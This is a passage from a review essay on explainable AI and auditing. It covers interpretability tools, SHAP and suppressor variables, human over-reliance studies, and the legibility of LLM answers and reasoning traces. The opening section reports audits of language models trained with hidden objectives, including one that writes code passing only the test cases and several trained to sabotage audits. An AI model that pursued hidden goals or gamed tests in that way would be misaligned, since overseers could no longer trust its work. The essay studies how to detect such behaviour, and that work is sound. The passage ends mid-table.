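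One of the inspection tools, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into patterns that researchers label in words. These patterns are also called features, although they are not input variables like income or debt. For a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with these patterns, up from 1 of 16, because the labels mentioned regulation and criticism of governments.

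The labels were just as relevant for another model but didn't help. This model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. One label described the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the hard part is coming up with the right hypothesis among so many, since checking one is easy. A radiologist who has never thought about hospital tags has the same difficulty coming up with the right hypothesis.

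Some newer tools try to make hypotheses easier to find. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer plain-language questions about another model's internal activity. The trained model outperformed earlier inspection methods on every test in which a model kept a secret. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compares a target model with a panel of others to find patterns unique to the target. In all six runs, a pattern for the planted objective ranked first. For a model that promoted an invented dessert brand, the texts matching the pattern contained the brand's name. But the ranking contrasted texts related to the objective with ordinary texts, so the researchers already knew which subject to examine.

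Planted objectives may also be easier to find than faults that arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* tested inspection tools on unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted. Agents with the tools were no better than agents that only read the transcript at predicting how changes to the prompt would affect the model.

Success also depends on whether the model hides its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it and did not flag either of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour, and five models are too few to give a reliable success rate.

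### A feature that matters and doesn't matter

Auditors in these games have a clear question, and whoever planted the objective knows the answer. An ordinary request for an explanation is often less clear. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, point out that a refused borrower might want to know why the system refused the loan or why they aren't creditworthy. The answer to the first question is in the model, but the second depends on the borrower's circumstances, and a model can predict well without representing those.

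A small example shows how far such answers can diverge. A model has to predict y from two features, x₁ and x₂. The quantity z determines y, and d is a disturbance that has nothing to do with z:

y = z, x₁ = z + d, x₂ = d.

The best model is x₁ − x₂, which always equals y because (z + d) − d = z = y. It gives x₂ a weight of −1, even though x₂ is only the disturbance d and provides no information about y on its own. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because the model uses it to remove noise from x₁.

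Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, analyse a version of this example and give blood pressure as a realistic case. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at every age, but healthy people's blood pressure also rises with age. Two patients both have a reading of 150, but the normal reading is 120 at the first patient's age and 145 at the second's, so the first is 30 above normal and the second only 5. The model needs age to tell them apart, although age is unrelated to the disease.

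When z is 1 and d is 3, x₁ is 4, x₂ is 3 and the output is 1. If z and d both average zero, the usual form of SHAP gives x₁ a score of +4 and the irrelevant feature, x₂, a score of −3, which is three times the size of the output.

Whether the score of −3 for x₂ is a mistake depends on the question. If someone edits x₂ in the computer and leaves x₁ alone, the output changes, so the score correctly describes the model's formula. If the disturbance itself changes, x₁ and x₂ move together and the output stays the same. If a scientist wants to know which features are related to y, the right score for x₂ is zero.

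### What would count as a correct explanation

Haufe and colleagues think people usually want to know about the relation to y, whether they are checking a model, looking for discoveries or choosing a treatment. They therefore propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property. For a feature xⱼ with an importance score eⱼ, it is

eⱼ indicates importance ⇒ xⱼ and y are statistically associated.

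They list several popular methods, including SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations, that fail this requirement by giving importance to suppressors. The problem arises even in a model as simple as x₁ − x₂. Common fidelity tests don't solve it either, because they remove a feature and check whether the model gets worse, and removing x₂ does make this model worse.

A hiring model that gives weight to sex may be discriminating, or it may be using sex to correct a distortion in another feature, as the blood-pressure model uses age. A regulator can't tell which from the weight alone and needs to know how the data came about. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation might show that changing a symptom would change a diagnosis, even though treating the symptom wouldn't cure the disease.

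A method called Pattern can meet the requirement. It measures how each feature varies with the output of a linear model. In the example, x₁ tends to rise with the output and x₂ doesn't, so only x₁ gets a score.

But the requirement is too strict for some purposes. Suppose a disease occurs when exactly one of two genes is present, and each gene is present in half the population, independently of the other. Half of the people with a given gene get the disease, and so do half of the people without it, so neither gene alone is associated with the disease. A method with the statistical association property would have to rate both genes as unimportant, although together they determine the disease completely. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention that scientists hope to discover complex interactions between genes with these methods.

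They accept that no single definition suits everyone. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know that the model uses x₂, while a doctor may need to know that x₂ has nothing to do with the disease. They propose starting with what users need to know, stating it formally, and only then designing a method and testing it on artificial data with known answers.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that researchers rarely work in this order. They used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainable AI from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its classification, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. The team agreed with 88% of a sample of 25 classifications, so the 11% figure is rough.

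Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 44% didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and about 24% hadn't known which method to choose. More of them had chosen a method because it was easy to implement (53%) or popular (47%) than because rigorous research supported it (29%). Even so, about three-quarters said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. People with good experiences may have been more likely to respond, and Kaur and colleagues' study shows that users can be enthusiastic about charts they misread.

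Moshkovitz and colleagues praise counterfactual explanations for having a precise aim, which is to find the smallest change that alters an output. Haufe and colleagues include them among the methods they criticise. Both assessments are reasonable, because the definition is precise about the model's output but doesn't cover the real-world outcome.

Even a precise definition of an explanation can let the provider choose which explanation to give. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells a refused applicant that a higher income, ten more years in the same job and a smaller loan would together have led to her approval. It doesn't mention that being male would have been enough by itself. Both explanations fit the definition because they describe changes that would alter the output, so the bank can pick the one that suits it.

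### Choosing an explanation before knowing the question

If different explanations answer different questions, someone has to match each question to an explanation. Vlases and Morrison (2026) argue in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* that current tools usually leave this to the user. A doctor might want to know why a model detected a tumour in a scan, but the software offers a choice of heat maps, counterfactuals and similar past cases. To choose well, the doctor has to know which questions each technique can answer before seeing any explanation.

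They write the user's situation as ω = (x, y, φ), where x is the input, y is the output and φ is what the user doesn't understand. If E*(ω) is the set of techniques that would resolve the user's uncertainty and ê is the technique the user picks, the selection problem occurs when

ê ∉ E*(ω).

For example, a borrower who wants to know how to get a loan next year needs a counterfactual explanation. If the borrower opens a SHAP chart instead, the explanation ê is outside the useful set, and the software cannot detect the mistake. The same happens if a developer has chosen the chart in advance for every customer.

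Vlases and Morrison propose letting users ask their question in ordinary language and having a language model choose the technique. They describe a design for medical images but no test of it, and they say researchers still need to find out how unreliable users' own choices are. Xuan and colleagues' chatbot study offers some support, since people who practised with the chatbot became better at recognising questions that a chart couldn't answer.

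Better matching would probably help people who can say what puzzles them. It would help the participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study who knew nothing about irrelevant signals less, because they had no reason to ask about one. Vlases and Morrison also accept that a user's words may not fully express their uncertainty.

### The case against full formalization

Demanding formal definitions is in tension with Doshi-Velez and Kim's account of why people need explanations. If a bank could define fairness completely, it could test its model against the definition, and far fewer people would have to read explanations to look for unfairness. Requiring everything to be specified in advance would therefore rule out the cases where explanations are most useful. The 1990s researchers had no formal definition of a correct explanation, but they could see that the asthma rule was dangerous.

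Formal definitions can also be wrong or unusable. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can formally prove a definition captures what people wanted, and they recommend seeking agreement among experts and users. They also cite a result by Karimi and colleagues that, in general, recommending actions that will reliably change a decision requires complete knowledge of how the features cause one another. Researchers rarely have this knowledge and can't get it just by observing data.

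Another objection is that useful methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of success, which was whether predictions improved, while research on explanations has no comparable measure. Auditing games now provide one for a narrow task by testing whether auditors find a planted objective. This test doesn't require a general definition of an explanation, but the results may not apply to faults that nobody planted.

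The demand is more reasonable when it applies only to the question an explanation answers. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask researchers to specify what they are explaining and to whom, but don't insist on mathematics. A bank could meet this standard by promising to tell every refused applicant the smallest realistic change in their finances that would have led to a loan. An auditor could check whether the bank kept that promise without a definition of fairness. But the explanations could all be correct while the model still treated women worse than men, so someone would have to check for that separately.

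## Limited time, early stopping and misjudged understanding

Even a correct answer to the right question takes time to read. A nurse at a bedside may have a minute or two, while a scientist can return to the same explanation for weeks. Lage and colleagues suggest that real applications might measure success by, for example, the rate of false alarms after at most two minutes of thought, or the number of publishable discoveries. In their alien experiments, going from one defined concept to five added about 24 seconds, which is a fifth of the two-minute limit but would hardly matter to the scientist.

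Readers also choose how long to look, and they often stop well before they have to.

### How long people look

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants saw data such as grades, debts and family background, and made a first prediction. Then they saw an AI's suggestion, with or without an explanation, and made a final prediction. The AI was right about 11 of the 15.

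All the explanations showed feature attributions, either as coloured highlights in the student's data, as a bar chart or as text. People who saw highlights took 1.9 times as long over the final choice as people who got no explanation. Those who saw the bar chart took 3.2 times as long, and those who saw text took 4.0 times as long. People took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice. The median time was 5.9 seconds, and in 45% of cases people spent less than five seconds.

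In one of the explanations, Spillner and colleagues had hidden an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The researchers admit that they hid it too well. It also came with the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) describes the same attitude among users who find an AI generally reliable: "It usually gets things right, so why bother?"

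The extra time did not clearly improve decisions. People were right 65.5% of the time on their own and 72.3% after seeing the AI's suggestion, but copying the AI every time would have been right 73.3% of the time. Final choices that took less than two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, and those that took more than 20 seconds were right 66.8% of the time. People probably took longer over the harder cases, so the lower accuracy doesn't mean that reading did harm.

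When the AI disagreed with someone's first choice, people switched 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% if it was wrong. Ideally, they would have switched only when it was right. The bar chart and the text changed more minds than the other versions. But among people with no experience of AI, those who got the text switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. For them, the text made the AI more persuasive and hardly helped them recognise its mistakes. People with AI experience did better with the text, switching 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong.

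Spillner and colleagues planned a different study and did this analysis afterwards, so the results need confirmation. The version with highlights and the version without explanations also came from an earlier round, in which the researchers had scripted the AI's suggestions, while the bar chart and the text explained a real model. That change may account for some of the differences between formats.

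### Working against a clock

Those participants were under no time pressure. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of a deadline by adapting the task of choosing medicines for aliens. Two medicines would work for each alien, but one treated more of its symptoms. Participants scored 1 for the better medicine, 0.5 for the other and 0 for a wrong one. The AI's average score was 0.70. The AI explained each recommendation by naming an intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, that led to the medicine under the alien's rules.

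In the main experiment, 316 people had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could. Some saw two timers, one for the whole session and one allowing 60 seconds per alien. They could go over the 60 seconds, but the second timer then turned red. One group had no AI help. Another saw the AI's recommendation and explanation along with the question, and a third saw them only after giving a first answer. A fourth group got a random mixture of these. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that people adopted.

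| AI help | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds, no timer | Seconds, timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| With the question | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| After a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

People who saw the AI's help at the same time as the question worked almost twice as fast under time pressure, and their score fell only slightly. But their over-reliance rose from 41% to 59% (p = 0.008). Under time pressure, they were also faster than people who had to answer before seeing the help (p = 0.02) and more likely to over-rely on it (p = 0.04), although the two groups' scores were similar.

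The score understates the increase in over-reliance. The AI failed to recommend the best medicine about 40% of the time, so a rise of 18 percentage points affects about 7% of all questions (0.40 × 0.18). Half of those inferior recommendations still earned half a point. In an emergency department, a few extra mistakes of this kind could matter more than the average suggests. Time pressure also reduced the score of people without AI help from 0.66 to 0.51, so people needed the AI more when they had less time to check it.

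This experiment can't show what the explanations contributed, because every recommendation came with one. In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without timers. After working with a timer, they kept up much of the pace without one, which suggests that hurrying can become a habit.

Swaroop and colleagues found that some people relied on the AI much more than others, and those who over-relied in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. On hard questions under time pressure, these over-reliers were 55% accurate when the AI's help came with the question and 70% accurate when it came after they had given a first answer. The people who over-relied less did about equally well either way, so the delay only slowed them down. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a single rule about when to show explanations won't suit everyone.

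Haduong and Smith (2025), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants made a first choice, saw advice from an AI that was wrong about half of the reviews, and made a final choice. In one condition, they earned a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer only if they gave it within 30 seconds.

Some participants saw LIME highlights with the advice, and others saw an explanation written by ChatGPT. In both groups, the time limit made people less likely to accept correct advice and less likely to reject wrong advice. The drop was statistically significant for ChatGPT's explanations. Yet people used only about 20 of their 30 seconds. One participant "ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it". In pilot studies by Lage and colleagues, people with a time limit guessed. A time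 limit may make people stop reading carefully even when they have enough time to do so.

In another condition, where a wrong answer cost people 80 cents, they took 40% longer over their first choice and 10% longer over the AI's advice, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. One reason may be that the explanations contained little worth studying. ChatGPT wrote them without information about how the AI had reached its verdict, and could write an explanation for either verdict.

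### Stopping at a good enough answer

Kaur's 2020 study found that data scientists often misread explanation charts. In *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024), Kaur, Conrad and colleagues tested whether such charts also make people stop investigating too soon. The 119 participants had practised machine learning for more than three years on average. They received a model that predicted income from census data and answered five multiple-choice questions about it, such as which feature they would remove and what change would raise a person's predicted income above $50,000.

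The control group had no ready-made explanations. They got some code, links and optional hints, but had to produce most charts themselves. Two groups got static charts, either the curves of a generalized additive model or SHAP charts. The other two got interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, which let users filter the data, edit a case and see how the prediction changes.

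| Group | Minutes | Effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanation | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 59% |
| Additive model, static | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 44% |
| SHAP, static | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 42% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 41% |
| What-If Tool | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 42% |

People with static charts finished four to five times faster than the control group but gave fewer correct answers. Their accuracy was about 17 percentage points below the control group's 59%, a relative drop of more than a quarter. The paper describes them as "17% less accurate".

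People spent as little time with the interactive tools as with the static charts, did no better and found the work harder, although the researchers had expected the tools to encourage them to explore. Some called the tools "stressful" and "burdensome". *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, reports mixed results for interactive explanations, so the problem may be these crowded tools rather than interactivity in general.

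Each question had five options, two of them correct, so random guessing would score 40%. The groups with explanations scored barely higher. They may have learned more than their scores reflect, because the researchers designed two of the three wrong options to be tempting. For example, one question showed a person's feature scores as bars and asked what the model had predicted, which participants could work out by adding up the scores. A tempting wrong option gave the opposite prediction, with one strongly negative bar as the reason.

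Kaur and colleagues explain the results as satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. In their example, a model predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger survived the sinking of the Titanic, and someone has to find a change that would reverse the prediction. Raising the age to 70 seems right, because older passengers were less likely to survive. But it doesn't reverse this prediction, because the passenger travelled first class. A person who satisfices might choose that answer without checking it.

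Satisficing is often sensible, since nobody can examine every feature and every case. But an explanation can seem good enough because it is easy to read. People who rated their tools as more usable put in less effort and took fewer hints. More accurate people also tended to be less confident in their answers (r = −0.25), but this may only reflect the difference between the groups, because the control group was both more accurate and less confident than the others.

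The control group also looked at explanations, but had to work to get them, and people may learn more from a chart they have produced themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations are useless. Everyone received the same $25 gift card however well they did, so those who found a plausible answer quickly had no financial reason to continue. Previous experience with machine learning did not make people less likely to settle for a good-enough answer.

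### When giving up is rational

Stopping early can also be the right decision. In *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue that an explanation can fail even if both sides are honest and motivated and know enough for it to work. They treat explaining as a search in which the explainer, who knows N concepts, has to find one of the K that the listener also knows and connect it with the new idea. For example, an engineer might help a doctor understand a random forest, which combines many decision trees, by comparing it to asking several colleagues for an opinion. But the consultation may end before the engineer thinks of that comparison.

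If the explainer tries concepts at random, the average number of attempts needed is

N / (K + 1).

For an explainer with 300 concepts, this is about 27 attempts if the two share 10 concepts, but only 10 if they share 29.

Neither of them knows K, and each failed attempt is a sign that it may be small. Suppose they have no idea how much they share, so they start by treating every possible value of K as equally likely. The first attempt then has a 1 in 2 chance of success. The chance falls to 1 in 3 after one failure and 1 in 4 after two. If a successful explanation is worth ten minutes of the listener's time, the first three attempts are worth 5, 3.3 and 2.5 minutes. If each attempt takes three minutes, the listener should give up after two failures, even though the third attempt might have succeeded.

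Truong and colleagues conclude that people will sometimes have to trust an AI without understanding it. The mathematics supports this, but "inevitable" is too strong, since a good teacher starts with concepts the listener probably knows instead of trying them at random. The model contains no data about people, so it can't show how often explanations fail for this reason.

It also assumes that the listener knows when an explanation has worked. Many of Kaur and colleagues' participants stopped at an answer that looked right but was wrong. They could not have correctly weighed the benefit of reading on, because they didn't know there was anything left to find.

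### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often overestimate how well they understand something until they have to explain it. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people lowered their ratings of their own knowledge after trying to explain how a device worked. They called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. It is stronger for causes and mechanisms, such as how a crossbow works, than for facts, procedures or the plots of films.

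*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) describes several possible reasons why people overestimate how well they understand a system. People who can name the parts of a system often assume they know how it works. They also have trouble imagining what a complete explanation would contain, which makes it hard to notice what is missing, and most rarely practise explaining complicated things. For example, a borrower may know that a bank looks at income, debt and missed payments without realising that debt only counts against people with low incomes.

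Chromik and colleagues suspected that SHAP encourages this mistake, because it gives every feature a simple score and hides how features interact. They tested 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online, none of them technical experts. Participants played the role of private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with an AI's prediction of the risk of default. Shading showed each feature's SHAP score. The predictions came from a random forest of 100 trees, which is too complicated to follow directly.

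Participants thought they understood the AI less well after the researchers had examined their understanding. This is consistent with their having overestimated it at first, but the lower rating doesn't prove that they had, because a difficult test can also make someone who understands well less confident. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that compare ratings with test results.

In some of these comparisons, ratings did reflect understanding. In the 2023 study by Xuan and colleagues, people found a chart of the model's decision boundary easy to understand and a description of the model's structure hard, and they scored higher when tested on what the chart showed than on what the description showed. In the experiments by Lage and colleagues, people rated counterfactual questions as harder than simulation questions and got more of them wrong. The difference in ratings was about one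 point on a five-point scale when the size of the rules varied.

People in these cases were judging the difficulty of something in front of them, but people's judgment was much less reliable when the answer wasn't on the page. In Xuan and colleagues' study, people who drew unsupported conclusions were more confident than those who didn't. In Hong and Roth's study, GPT-4's explanations raised participants' confidence but hardly improved their accuracy. Ratings can therefore help a designer find a confusing chart, but the designer has to test people's understanding to find out whether a chart that seems clear has misled them.

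*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes pairing explanations so that readers don't draw unwarranted conclusions about what a single explanation leaves unspecified. More explanations may not be enough, since people in Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi's interviews kept some of their mistaken beliefs after seeing three kinds together. Asking readers to predict a few outputs before they rely on an explanation might work better, because it could show them what they don't know.

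### The theory that explanations exhaust their readers

In *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, Margondai and Mouloua (2026) propose that explanations use up the mental capacity people need to benefit from them. In their theory, an explanation makes people question their own judgment, which takes up working memory. When the load becomes too great, people lose their sense of control and stop using the AI. The same explanation could therefore help someone at the start of a session and overwhelm them later.

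The theory takes the form of a mathematical model. A person's sense of control starts at 1 and fluctuates randomly around a trend. The trend depends on I, the amount of explanation on a scale from 0 to 5:

μ(I) = 0.10 − 0.05I − 0.01I².

The sense of control tends to grow when I is below about 1.5 and to shrink when I is higher. The person gives up when it falls to 0.9 − 0.1W, where W is the number of items their working memory can hold. For someone with a W of 4, that limit is 0.5. If I is also 4, the trend is −0.26, and the average time before the person gives up is

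ln(1/0.5) / (0.02 + 0.26) ≈ 2.5 units.

The 0.02 comes from the random fluctuations. Margondai and Mouloua assume that a unit is ten minutes, so this person would last about 25 minutes.

Margondai and Mouloua calculated these figures from a model rather than measuring them. They chose the model's constants to fit general findings from psychology, and did not estimate them from people reading explanations. What the paper calls validation compares 5,000 simulated runs of the model with formulas derived from the same model. Agreement shows that the algebra is right, not that people behave this way. The formulas also don't match all the values in the paper. With no explanation, the formula gives an average sense of control of about 2.7 after ten units, but one table gives 1.27.

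The model also can't show that a moderate amount of explanation is best, because a rise and then a fall in decision quality is built into its formula. In the simulations, a policy that adjusts explanations to the user's state leads to better decisions than always or never explaining, but Margondai and Mouloua calculated that policy to be the best under their own assumptions. They report that tests with people are under way.

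They do cite some human evidence. In a study by Wanner and colleagues, physicians achieved 55% with global explanations, which took a lot of effort, and 81% to 87% with local ones, which took little. Simple overload could explain this difference without gradual exhaustion. It could also explain why people found Kaur and colleagues' interactive tools tiring and used them only briefly. To support the new theory, a study would have to show that the same explanation becomes less helpful as a session goes on.

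Until then, it would be risky to follow the theory's advice to withhold explanations from tired users. A tired nurse may be especially likely to miss the AI's mistakes, and without an explanation would have less information for finding them. Margondai and Mouloua themselves ask whether it would be fair to give people with less working memory less information.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

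*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that if people weigh the effort of reading an explanation against the benefit, an explanation should help when it makes the AI's answer easier to check. A person can accept the AI's answer, check it or do the task alone. The paper argues that explanations failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier experiments because using them took as much effort as doing the task without them.

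Suppose a loan officer needs ten minutes to check an applicant's file. A SHAP chart with a long bar for missed payments doesn't save much time, because the officer still has to find out whether the applicant really missed those payments. An explanation that gives the date of each missed payment and links to the bank's record might reduce the check to one minute. An officer with a queue of applicants is much more likely to spend one minute than ten.

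Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes, where following a proposed route is usually much easier than finding one. The experiments varied people's pay and the difficulty of the explanations. Kaur and colleagues cite them as evidence that over-reliance can fall when the task and the incentives change. They accept that paying for correct answers might have improved their own results too, but think the payment would have to be substantial for professionals with full-time jobs.

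The account also fits several other results. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, the explanation named one intermediate symptom, which people could look up in the rules. Without a timer, people who saw the AI's help together with the question scored 0.77, compared with 0.70 for the AI alone and 0.66 for people alone. The advantage over both was statistically significant only among the half of participants who over-relied less on the AI. Under time pressure, each second mattered more and people checked less.

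The explanations of student dropout didn't make the AI's predictions easier to check. A bar chart might show that a student's grades had influenced the AI, but the participant still had to judge whether a student with those grades would graduate. Spending longer reading the explanation didn't make that judgment much easier. Similarly, the people who stood to lose 80 cents for each mistake had a reason to be careful, but ChatGPT's explanations gave them no good way to check its advice.

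An explanation can be easy to look at but hard to check. The static charts in Kaur and colleagues' study took the least effort, yet people still gave many wrong answers. Even a quick and reliable check covers only part of the decision. A loan officer who follows the link and finds the missed payment knows that the bank's data are correct, but not whether the model gives that payment too much weight.

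## Explanations of language models: long texts and large graphs

Checking one missed payment is quick because the explanation points to a single line in the bank's records. Language models usually give people much more to read. A chatbot might answer the refused borrower's question in 400 words, after writing several thousand words of reasoning. A researcher who looks inside the model may find millions of connections between its internal features, even for a short question.

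### Long answers in real conversations

In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) looked for signs of difficulty in more than 84,000 conversations about finance and health, which ChatGPT and Gemini users in the United States had agreed to share for payment. The researchers couldn't test what each person had understood, so they relied on whether people repeated an earlier request in similar words or said that the last answer was confusing or made no sense.

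The researchers then measured the answers that came before the trouble started. Length was the average number of words in an answer. Density was the number of nouns, verbs and adjectives divided by the number of other words. For reading ease, they used the Flesch score, where a higher number means easier text:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

In the finance conversations, length alone did not predict whether people would say they were confused, but length combined with density did. Longer answers were associated with more confusion when they were dense and less confusion when they were less dense. The two trends crossed at about 150 to 200 words. One plausible reason is that extra words help when they explain an idea but make an answer harder to follow when they keep adding new ideas.

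Surprisingly, long answers were associated with less confusion when the text was hard to read by its Flesch score, and with more confusion when it was easy. But the score depends only on the length of words and sentences. "If the swap is not rolled, the rate can jump" scores 112, which is very easy, although few borrowers would know what it means. Several hundred words of such sentences could be hard to follow.

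Neither pattern appeared in the health conversations, so they may be specific to finance or due to chance. In health, length alone was statistically significantly associated with confusion, but the published odds ratio per word is rounded to 1.00, so it doesn't show the direction. Only the combination of answer length and vocabulary variety gave the same result in both subjects. When answers were short, more varied vocabulary was associated with fewer repeated requests, and this association weakened as answers got longer.

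Longer answers were also associated with fewer repeated requests overall, with the odds falling by about 0.3% per word, or roughly a quarter per 100 words. This may have little to do with understanding, because the analysis didn't adjust for the number of prompts in a conversation, and someone who leaves after one long answer can't repeat a request.

A person's goal was more strongly associated with confusion than most properties of the text were. In finance conversations, the odds of confusion were about 2.6 times as high when someone was trying to learn about a topic, and about 25% lower when someone was looking up a simple fact. All of these results are correlations, and they leave out people who misread an answer without noticing, as many did in the experiments on misjudged understanding.

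An experiment can separate the effect of an explanation's length from that of the question's difficulty. Wang and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment in which Friedman and colleagues varied the length of a language model's explanations. When the model's reasoning was wrong, people found the error most accurately with medium-length explanations.

### Long answers to confused students

The association with length was clearer among people who were already confused. In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,851 exchanges between undergraduates and an AI tutor in a course on artificial intelligence. They used a language model to find 1,718 cases in which a student was still confused about something the tutor had said, and compared the tutor's next answer with the student's next message.

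Each extra 100 words in an answer was associated with 20% lower odds that the student would show understanding and 10% higher odds that the student would still be confused. Students showed understanding in 11.7% of all cases, so 20% lower odds would reduce this to about 9.6%. They showed understanding in 16.2% of cases in the quarter with the shortest answers, compared with 6.1% in the quarter with the longest.

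These figures are correlations too. A hard problem can lead to a long answer and leave the student confused, whatever the answer's length. The measure of understanding is also generous, because it includes students who moved on to a new topic without expressing further confusion, and some of them may have given up.

Answers with an analogy, comparison or example had about twice the odds of being understood, but this estimate is imprecise because only 90 answers contained one. If both this estimate and the one for length are right, an example makes up for about 330 extra words. Encouraging language made no detectable difference.

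The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Wang and colleagues included everyone who asked about money or health, and most of them showed no sign of trouble. The students had a specific problem and had to search answers averaging 442 words for the part that dealt with it. Neither study shows that shortening the answers would have helped, and the experiment by Friedman and colleagues suggests that an explanation can also be too short.

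### Reading a model's working

Many language models write a step-by-step reasoning trace before the final answer, and the trace can be much longer than the answer. In principle, the borrower could read the trace to see where a mistake came from. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to do this with a trace that contained errors.

Several of the nine readers found the trace too long and wanted a summary. Four had trouble connecting conclusions to the steps behind them, because the model kept correcting itself, branching off and returning to earlier points. One complained of "abrupt jumps" between steps. They also focused on different things. One judged the initial plan, another went to the main assumptions and results, and a third looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. They had to leave the trace and search the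 web to check facts.

Uncertainty expressed early in a trace can also disappear later. Chen and colleagues describe a trace in which a model tried to recall a baseball player's statistics from 1977. It first wrote "but I'm not sure", but later treated the same figures as established, although it had found no new evidence. Someone who read only the last part would have had no reason to question them.

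Most people can't see the full trace. According to the same paper, in March 2026 the chat products of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed users only a summary, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the whole text.

### Testing whether a weaker model can continue

Developers also want readable traces because they hope to use small, cheap language models to check the work of stronger ones. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) therefore defines legibility by how easily a weaker model can work with a trace. The study measured it on 84,396 traces from 12 openly available models answering competition mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law school admission tests.

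Three of their measures concern wasted text: length, redundancy and backtracking. Redundancy is the share of sentences that closely match an earlier one. Backtracking is the number of steps in which the model reverses or changes its approach, as judged by another language model.

These measures aren't enough, because a trace that consists only of "the answer is 5" would do perfectly on all of them. The researchers therefore added transfer utility, which measures how much a partial trace helps a weaker model. They cut each trace off at various points, gave the weaker model everything up to that point and asked it to finish the problem. The score is

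(1/n) Σₓ a(x),

where a(x) is the weaker model's accuracy after the first x% of the steps, and n is the number of cut-off points.

Suppose a trace is cut off at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. If the weaker model's accuracy at these points is 20%, 40%, 60% and 100%, the trace scores 55%. If accuracy stays at 20% until the last step reveals the answer, the score is 40%. A trace that opened with the answer would score higher than either, so a separate measure checks whether the help is spread evenly. The ranking also stayed similar when the scores were recalculated without the parts that came after the correct answer first appeared.

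The table shows six of the 12 models. All figures except accuracy are ranks. The best rank, 1, means the shortest traces, the least redundancy, the least backtracking or the most help to a weaker model.

| Model | Accuracy | Length | Redundancy | Backtracking | Transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
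| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 2 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

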